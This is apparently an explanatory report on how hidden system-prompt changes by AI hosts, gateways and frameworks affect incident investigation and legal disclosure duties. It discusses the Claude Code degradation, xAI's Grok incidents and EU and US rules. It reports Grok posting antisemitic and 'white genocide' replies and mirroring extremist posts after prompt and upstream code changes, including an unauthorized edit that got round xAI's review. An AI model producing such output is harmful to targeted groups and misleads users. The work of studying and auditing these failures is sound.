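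InfoQ also reports two complaints from Reddit. The first was that Claude Code handed tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than users expected, and that this was visible only in detailed logs. The second was that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had removed the length limits. The lines the user quoted, such as "short and concise", aren't the ones Anthropic said it removed, so they show that the prompt still favored brevity but aren't evidence that Anthropic had failed to remove the 25-word limit.

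A few people said they had noticed the same decline when using Claude through other companies' harnesses. Careful measurements would have been important, since a fault in Claude Code can't explain bad results in a different product, but only these recollections exist.

An investigator could therefore be nearly certain that the three changes happened. They could also be fairly confident that the deletion bug harmed the sessions it reached, because the mechanism is clear and the reported symptoms fit it. There is also good evidence that medium effort did some harm, since Anthropic's tests showed a small loss. The investigator should be only moderately confident about the length instruction's effect. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the three changes account for all the complaints.

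### What the shop could have recorded

All three changes were in the requests that Claude Code sent from users' computers. If the shoe shop had recorded its outgoing requests throughout the spring, it could have compared them and found each change.

| Change | What the recorded requests would have contained |
|---|---|
| Default effort | An `effort` value of medium where it had been high |
| Deletion bug | `clear_thinking_20251015` with `keep:1` on every request after an idle hour |
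| Length instruction | A new sentence in the system prompt |

The token counts in the responses would have been another clue to the deletion bug, because the cached share of the input would have fallen. Recordings would also have shown how often Claude Code called Haiku, since each request names the model.

With this evidence, the shop could have set the effort back to high in the first week of March. For the deletion bug, it could have told Anthropic exactly which setting was stuck. It could also have recreated each change through the API to see its effect, while Anthropic still offered the same models.

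But few users would have had such recordings. Claude Code's built-in option for logging complete requests arrived on April 16, the day of the last change, and before then a user would have needed a proxy. Claude Code also deletes saved sessions after a set period. The user who claimed authorship of the AMD report said the default was 20 days, while an entry in the changelog implies 30. By April 23, a 30-day limit would have deleted all sessions from before March 24, including every one from before the effort change, so users with that limit could not have compared old behavior with new. The user who claimed authorship still had the older logs and advised others to raise the limit to a year.

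You can't tell from the requests what happens on the host's servers. The same user suspected that Anthropic was reducing the model's reasoning when its systems were busy. Such a reduction wouldn't have changed the requests, but the answers in the shop's weekly test conversations might have used fewer output tokens. A drop in output tokens with unchanged requests would have pointed to the host.

### Two incidents at xAI

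Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers people in public on the social network X. Its users had no requests to record, because someone who mentions the bot can see only their post and the reply. xAI's own systems assemble everything in between.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The next day, xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI also admitted that its existing review of prompt changes "was circumvented" and promised extra checks on its employees.

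xAI gave the time as "PST", although California was on daylight time in May. Read literally, that is 11:15 UTC, but if xAI meant local time, it is 10:15. An hour could matter when an investigator is matching replies to changes, which is a good reason to keep the timeline in UTC.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the people involved. Outsiders could confirm the strange replies, which were public, but they couldn't confirm who had edited the prompt or how they had avoided the review. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February. xAI didn't say whether the edit in May was connected to replies in which Grok questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

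Afterwards xAI published Grok's system prompts on GitHub. BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports that xAI promised to publish every Grok system prompt from then on. The published prompts helped outsiders in July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) found that over the July 4 weekend xAI had added a line to the public instructions telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the line on Tuesday, July 8.

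xAI gave a different cause. In the statement reprinted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), it blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot" and said this was independent of the language model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* has more of the statement. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and added old, discarded instructions about how the bot should interpret users' posts. It ran for 16 hours, until xAI temporarily disabled the bot. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that one of these instructions led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones. xAI said it had removed the old code, restructured the system and was publishing the new prompt.

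The timing fits xAI's account. The "politically incorrect" line had been in place since the weekend, and xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning after the code update. But the line may have contributed, because a bot that copies the tone of extremist posts might go further if it is also allowed to be offensive. xAI removed the line and disabled the bot on the same day, so the end of the bad replies doesn't show whether the line or the update was responsible. To find out, someone would have to run the same posts through Grok with the line and the update's instructions together, with each alone, and with neither.

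Publishing the prompt let outsiders examine a dated change, but it didn't show them the final request, because upstream code had added instructions that weren't in the current prompt. Anyone who treated the GitHub file as a complete record of Grok's instructions on July 8 would have blamed the wrong sentence, or at least missed another one.

In both companies' incidents, outsiders had to rely on the company for the decisive evidence. They relied less on Anthropic, because Claude Code's requests start on the user's computer, but only Anthropic could check its servers, internal experiments and full test results. xAI also held all the requests, so outsiders couldn't test its explanation against any of them. This dependence is a problem even if both companies were honest. Anthropic's own staff couldn't reproduce the faults at first, and an outsider with access to the same systems might have tried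 something they hadn't.

### What investigators need to obtain

Ezell and colleagues set out what such an outsider would ask for, and sort the causes of incidents with AI agents into three kinds. System factors include training, system prompts and the code around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and any outside information, such as a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent notices, interprets, decides or acts. One incident can involve all three. For instance, the Claude Code deletion bug was a fault in the code around the model, but it could have led to errors of understanding because it removed the reasons for earlier decisions.

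To tell these causes apart, investigators need three groups of records:

| Records | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete inputs and outputs of every model and every other component, with times and session identifiers |
| System documentation | Exact model and system version, and settings that aren't sensitive | Change logs for each version, including changes to the surrounding code |
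| Tool information | Each tool's version, abilities and instructions | What the agent did with the tool, what came back, and any errors |

The requirement to log every component is the most useful for investigating hidden prompt changes. With records of the upstream code's inputs and outputs, an investigator could have seen where Grok's old instructions entered. Change logs covering the surrounding code would have narrowed the search to July 7. A deployer's minimum record overlaps with this list but can't include the companies' internal logs.

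Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to be able to rerun an incident with the same model version and software. For serious cases they propose secure access to the company's systems, including in-person visits, though they accept that not every incident justifies such an intrusion. They warn that retention limits can mean the records are gone before an investigation starts. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers arrange for nothing to be kept. These customers get more privacy but can't expect the host to explain an old answer.

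Existing reporting schemes collect much less. Ezell and colleagues compared public databases, companies' own feedback systems and government schemes. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor draw on news articles, so their entries don't contain activity logs or details of the system. Both could record that Grok praised Hitler, but not the request that produced the reply. OpenAI can find the logs for a complaint if the user supplies the conversation's ID, but the logs stay inside the company, which has little incentive to share unflattering findings.

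The government schemes were only starting. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Under a draft of the accompanying code of practice, companies would report the chain of events and a root cause analysis, as far as they could reconstruct them. Ezell and colleagues point out that the EU hadn't explained how companies should do the analysis or which records they should use.

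*AIR* (2026) describes a system that automatically detects an incident while an agent is working, contains it, repairs the damage where possible and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. The researchers tested it on agents that write code, control robots and operate computers, judging by hand whether each response had worked, and found it robust with the coding agent. Such a system could stop the shoe shop's agent from issuing the same mistaken refund twice. But a rule against the refund wouldn't reveal whether the shop, the gateway or the host had added the instruction that caused it, and that instruction could still cause other kinds of incidents.

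## Meeting disclosure duties when no one holds the whole prompt

Investigators usually have to ask companies for their records, but regulators can sometimes demand them. The EU's AI Act sets out which companies must keep logs, write instructions, help each other comply and report serious incidents. In the European Commission's online edition, *Article 13* deals with instructions, *Article 25* with suppliers, *Article 26* with deployers, *Article 53* with general-purpose models and *Article 73* with serious incidents. None of these articles mentions prompts, so it takes some interpretation to decide whether they apply to a framework's default prompt, a gateway's rewrite or a host's hidden sentence.

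### A hospital assistant

Suppose a software vendor sells hospitals an assistant for emergency departments. The assistant reads the notes on each new patient and suggests whom the doctors should see first. The vendor built it with an open-source framework, sends its requests through a commercial gateway and rents the model from a host. Three things happen to the text on the way, all of which have counterparts in real products:

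- The framework's default prompt tells the model to make reasonable assumptions instead of asking questions, as one of Deep Agents' profiles does.
- The gateway cuts the middle out of long notes, as OpenRouter's compression can. The missing part includes a nurse's remark that a man with a head injury takes blood thinners.
- The host leaves the fixed date from Meta's Llama 3.1 template in place. The model receives a date in July 2024, so it can't work out that a baby with a fever is six weeks old.

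The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include those used for emergency patient triage (Annex III). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A "deployer" is whoever uses the system under their own authority. The vendor is therefore the assistant's provider, and the hospital is its deployer. If the hospital's own engineers had built the assistant, the hospital would have both sets of duties.

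These duties don't apply yet. The amending law, reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them when it entered into force on July 27, 2026. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Software that helps to decide on a patient's care can itself be a medical device, so the vendor may need a lawyer to tell it which date applies. The classification could also affect how much the vendor has to do, because the Commission must specify by August 2, 2027 where existing product law already protects people equally well, and some of the AI Act's requirements may then shrink.

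Other parts of the Act already apply. The European Commission explains that since August 2, 2026, companies have had to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one. If patients typed their symptoms into the assistant themselves, it would have to make clear that it was an AI system, but it wouldn't have to disclose the instructions it had been given.

### Logs and instructions

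Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations that may lead to a "substantial modification", a legal term for certain unplanned changes to a system. A new prompt could be one of these changes. The article lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, which must log matching input data, among other things, so the triage vendor could argue that a record of times and errors is enough. But a log without prompt versions would be little help in finding a substantial modification made through a new prompt.

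The vendor's own log can cover the framework's text, but not the gateway's cuts or the host's date.

Article 26 requires the hospital to keep the system's logs for at least six months, and Article 19 gives the vendor the same duty. Data protection law can change that period. Both articles cover only logs under the hospital's or vendor's control. The gateway and the host hold the records that would explain what happened to the two patients, but carrying the triage system's requests doesn't make them its providers or deployers. A host that deletes its records after 30 days, as Anthropic did by default in 2025, breaks neither article, so a family that complains after two months might find half of the evidence gone.

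The instructions for use under Article 13 must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover circumstances that could affect the system's accuracy or create risks to health, any changes the vendor planned in advance, software updates, and how the hospital can collect and interpret the logs. The vendor doesn't have to include the prompt, but if it knows that the system drops the middle of long notes, it must tell the hospital, because the loss affects accuracy.

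The duty is less clear if nobody has told the vendor about a prompt change. Article 13 covers any "known or foreseeable" circumstance that may lead to risks to health. A vendor can easily foresee that a gateway will compress prompts if the gateway's documentation says so. It is harder to foresee that a host will add the date without documenting it, but developers have now found hidden dates in several products, so a vendor can reasonably foresee that a host might add one, even if it can't foresee the wording.

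### What suppliers have to share

Article 25(4) is the best legal basis for asking about hidden modifications. The vendor and anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service or component for the high-risk system must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus amended this paragraph, which now names AI models explicitly. It therefore covers both the gateway and the host.

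However, the two sides decide what the agreement covers. A gateway provider could sign one that includes uptime and security but leaves out compression, and a vendor that had never heard of compression might not notice.

The paragraph doesn't apply to people who release tools, services or components to the public under a free and open-source license, so the framework's developers don't have to sign anything, even if their default prompt contributes to a death. The exemption is reasonable because volunteers can't negotiate with every company that downloads their code, and anyone can read the default prompt in that code. The vendor still has to comply with the Act, so it has to find out what the framework adds to the prompt.

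The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, so the supplier of an open model may still need an agreement. A gateway company that runs open-source software such as LiteLLM as a paid service, with its own private settings, probably needs one too, because the public can download the software but not the service. The vendor also can't avoid its duties by releasing the whole assistant as open source, because the Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk ones.

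Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough documentation for "a good understanding" of the models' capabilities and limitations. If the developer also hosts the model, a vendor building on it could argue that a sentence in the prompt is a limitation it needs to understand if the sentence makes the model get dates wrong. But the article covers the model, and the developer could reply that the sentence is part of its hosting service. If another company hosts the model, the developer may not know about the sentence. Developers that publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under an open license are exempt from this requirement, unless the model poses systemic risk.

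A gateway is unlikely to acquire these duties by editing prompts, because the edits don't change the model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that Commission guidance from July 2025 limits when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider.

### When a new prompt makes a new system

A change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if the vendor didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, or alters the purpose for which the vendor assessed the system. The system then needs a new assessment. If a customer or another third party makes the change, that party takes over the provider's legal duties.

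*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research center CERRE, lists changes that could affect compliance, including "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities" and new tools, data sources and agent scaffolding. The list is a suggestion for the Commission, whose own guidelines were still pending in June 2026. CERRE also recommends publishing examples of changes that do and don't count. The EU already has such examples and a flowchart for medical-device software, and the vendor could use them as a rough guide in the meantime.

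Adding "Use our ward's abbreviations" to the prompt would probably be routine, but adding "Also recommend which patients can go home" would change the assistant's purpose, and the hospital could become the provider of a new high-risk system. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer uses a vendor's settings page to lower the cutoff for shortlisting job applicants. This small edit may change the system's risks even though nobody has changed its code or training data.

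A prompt can also turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one. If the hospital wrote a triage prompt for a general office chatbot, the hospital would become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker would then have to help with documentation, known failures and access for testing, unless the maker had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. According to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the draft guidelines wouldn't let a company rely on an exclusion in its terms of service if its marketing promotes the same uses.

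It is much less clear what happens when the host edits its hidden text. CERRE describes a similar problem with four linked systems in a hospital. The first system estimates the risks of surgery, and its maker recalibrates it under a plan covered by the original assessment. Another company's system uses those estimates to raise alarms about patients on the ward. That second system may now work less well, although nobody has altered it and no single change counts as a substantial modification.

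Article 25 covers any "other third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system. Read literally, this could include a gateway operator whose new compression setting makes triage less accurate. But a regulator would probably start with the vendor, because the gateway operator changed its own service for all its customers and may not know that one of them serves hospitals.

The vendor can plan for such changes in its original assessment. For example, it could state that the host may add a date and formatting rules, then test the assistant with a correct date, a wrong date and no date. It would have to describe the planned changes in the hospital's instructions. This won't cover an instruction that nobody imagined, but it would have caught the problem with the baby's age.

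### After a death

If the man with the head injury waits four hours and dies, the hospital must tell the vendor immediately, and then the authorities. Under Article 73, the vendor must report the death as soon as it suspects that the assistant caused it, and no later than 10 days after learning of the death. The limit is 15 days for most other serious incidents and two days for some, such as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

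The vendor doesn't have to know which layer was at fault before it reports, and its first report can be incomplete. This is sensible, given that Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm a bug in its own product.

The vendor must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Deleting the framework's line from the live assistant to see whether triage improves would require notice, but testing the same deletion on a separate copy shouldn't. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Commission's draft guidance repeats this restriction, and that authorities may order measures, including recalls, within seven days of receiving a report.

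But the restriction applies to the vendor, so the gateway could turn off its compression the next morning and the host could correct its date. Both would probably mean well, but their changes would make the incident harder to reproduce.

If the assistant is also a medical device, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The vendor would report the death under medical-device law instead.

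### The code of practice does ask for system prompts

Chan (2026) explains in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that companies that sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models must describe to the Commission's AI Office how they intend each model to behave. The description must include "the system prompt", the model's principles, how it should rank conflicting instructions and the topics it should refuse. Companies that haven't signed should explain how their own measures compare with the code's.

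One model can have many system prompts, and the code doesn't specify which ones it covers. Chan argues that it covers the prompts for all of a company's own products, including its API. In Chan's example, Grok 4's chat prompt included an instruction to take a nonpartisan view of certain political questions, but its API prompt didn't. If the AI Office had only the API prompt, it wouldn't know about this instruction, which might reduce manipulation.

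If Chan is right, OpenAI would have to disclose any date and style rules it adds to developers' requests, and Anthropic would have to disclose the prompt it adds when a request contains tools. Chan presumes that Anthropic publishes no API prompt because it has none, which overlooks this prompt.

This requirement is narrow. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is relevant only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. Chan thinks the code is unlikely to cover prompts written by other companies, because a model developer can't foresee them. It therefore probably leaves out text from the framework, the gateway and the vendor. The report also goes to the AI Office, so the hospital wouldn't receive it.

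Chan also wants the Office to check that the prompts it receives are the ones in use. It could compare them with prompts that outsiders have extracted, while allowing for errors, and ask how the company prevents unauthorized changes.

### Who has to hold what

The table applies the EU rules to the triage assistant, as they will stand once the postponed duties begin.

| Information | Who must hold or share it | What nobody has to do |
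|---|---|---|
| Framework's default prompt | The vendor must log relevant events and explain known effects on accuracy | The framework's developers don't have to warn the vendor of changes |
| Gateway's rewrite | The gateway and the vendor must agree in writing on the information the vendor needs | Keep the text from before and after the rewrite |
| Host's hidden text | The host and the vendor must make a similar agreement; a developer that signed the code probably gives its own prompts to the AI Office | Show the wording to the hospital |
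| Logs | The vendor and the hospital must keep those they control for at least six months | Keep the gateway's and the host's logs for that long |
| Serious incident | The hospital must tell the vendor and the authorities, and the vendor must report and investigate | The gateway and the host don't have to leave their services unchanged |
| Complete final request, with the source of each line | Nobody | Assemble it |

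A regulator could try to assemble the final request by asking each company for its part. This would work only if the companies had kept the text, and even then confidentiality rules could prevent the regulator from publishing it. In the code's transparency chapter, the European Commission (2025) reminds recipients of model documentation that they must protect trade secrets.

### What the US government asks for

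In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. The order lists disclosing the system prompt as one way a company can meet the neutrality requirement.

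In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. For every purchase of a language model, an agency must request four things, which don't include the system prompt: an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or system, user guides, and a way to report biased answers.

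An agency that wants more can ask for the "system-level prompts" that guide answers, especially where information is incomplete or open to interpretation. If the seller didn't develop the model, the agency can also ask what controls the seller has added, including system prompts, filters and further training. A veterans' hospital that bought the triage assistant could use this provision to ask for the vendor's prompt.

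It might not get details of the gateway's changes, though, because the provision covers controls that the seller applies, and the gateway is the seller's supplier. Cutting the middle out of a patient's notes also may not count as a control on the model's output. Vought acknowledges that agencies often buy through resellers, and that the information they can get then depends on whether the original developer will cooperate.

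The guidance also does little about later changes. Under it, agencies should consider requiring new disclosures when a seller adds AI features or components, but a reworded prompt might not count as either. Agencies need to add the new requirements to existing contracts only as far as practicable, and at the latest before extending them. Hickok (2026) criticizes this weak scrutiny of existing contracts and objects to letting sellers evaluate themselves.

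The guidance is still in force and will end on December 11, 2027, unless the budget office extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and a May acquisition letter from the Department of Energy (2026) suggests that at least one agency was applying the guidance.

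State laws focus on companies that develop the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect in January 2027. New York sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, and Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028. A framework or gateway company that doesn't develop such models is probably outside all three laws. The laws also mainly address catastrophic risks, so even the model's developer probably wouldn't have to report a mistake about one patient.

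### Should companies publish their system prompts?

Companies already differ in which prompts they disclose. According to Chan, as of March 2026, xAI published prompts for Grok 4's API, its chat assistant and its bot on X. Anthropic published them for its web and phone apps, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind hadn't provided theirs. Microsoft's suggested prompt for Azure deployers included an instruction for the model to keep its rules confidential.

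Neumann and colleagues argue for openness on grounds of accountability. They want auditors to examine system prompts because the prompts can bias a model's answers in ways that users can't detect or correct. Neumann and Singh add that an audit must cover the interactions between components to establish who contributed to a fault, who should fix it and who owes the injured person a remedy. In the hospital case, the dead man's family can't object to the instruction "make reasonable assumptions" if they don't know it exists.

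The main argument for secrecy is that published safety instructions help attackers. This risk is real for text that describes what a filter looks for. For most other text it seems small, because outsiders already extract and share system prompts. Secrecy then mostly keeps the text from honest customers, who may have agreed not to extract it.

Companies can also claim that their prompts are trade secrets. This is plausible for a triage prompt that a vendor spent months testing with doctors, but not for a line giving today's date. AWS publishes its agent templates in full. Neither the EU code nor the US guidance treats system prompts as too secret for officials to request. Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, but lets them ask for system prompts.

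Publishing a prompt also makes it easier to game. If patients learned that the triage prompt gave priority to a particular phrase, some would use it. Companies could also game a publication rule by publishing a bland prompt and moving awkward instructions into tool descriptions, training or upstream code like xAI's.

A host should publish dated versions of the text it adds to every customer's request. That text has little commercial value, and it can affect thousands of products that the host knows nothing about. The triage vendor has a better case for keeping its own prompt private, but the hospital and its auditors should be able to read it in confidence. Only auditors and regulators need to see detailed filter rules.

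### Contract terms that fill the gaps

The vendor needs written agreements with the gateway and the host anyway, and it can use them to ask for what the law leaves out rather than wait for lawmakers to settle this. Article 25 allows the AI Office to publish free, voluntary model terms for suppliers of tools, services and components. The sample terms below are a starting point for a lawyer.

| Term | Sample wording |
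|---|---|
| List of changes | "The supplier will list everything it adds to, rewrites in or removes from model input, with the current wording of any added text." |
| Change notice | "The supplier will give 30 days' notice of changes to this list. For urgent safety changes, it will give notice within 24 hours of making them." |
| Off switch | "A setting in each request will disable all changes on the list, except safety text that the list identifies as permanent." |
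| No silent cuts | "If a request exceeds a limit, the supplier will return an error." |
| Records | "The supplier will keep each request as it arrived and as it left, or as the model read it, for six months." |
| Audit access | "Within five working days, the supplier will show an independent auditor the final request for any response ID, in confidence." |
| Incident freeze | "After notice of a serious incident, the supplier will preserve the versions involved and will tell the vendor before changing them." |
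| Subcontractors | "The supplier will obtain the same terms from any company that receives requests from it." |

Thirty days would give the vendor time to test triage with the new text before patients depend on it. A large host could list prompt changes on a public page, as OpenAI's representative once proposed, instead of writing to each customer.

The vendor should test the off switch before relying on it by comparing token counts with the setting on and off. "No silent cuts" also creates work, because the assistant needs a safe way to respond to an error. It could tell the nurse that the notes are too long and that a doctor needs to read them. This is less convenient than an automatic answer, but much better than one that ignores the blood thinners.

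Keeping records for six months matches the minimum for the vendor's and the hospital's logs, but it leaves patients' notes on a gateway's servers for that long. The gateway could instead return the rewritten text to the vendor with each answer and keep only a signed hash. The incident freeze needs flexibility too, because nobody should leave a dangerous setting in place just to preserve evidence. The supplier can fix the live service at once if it keeps a copy of the old version that investigators can run.

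The contract needs a penalty to enforce any of this. Vought advises agencies to make their disclosure requirements a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. The vendor could ask for the right to leave without a fee after any undisclosed change.

If a large host won't negotiate, a small vendor could run an open model on its own servers or choose a service that lets customers edit the default text. If it stays with the host, it should tell the hospital in the instructions for use that the host may add text the vendor can't see or switch off. The hospital can then decide whether that is acceptable in an emergency department.
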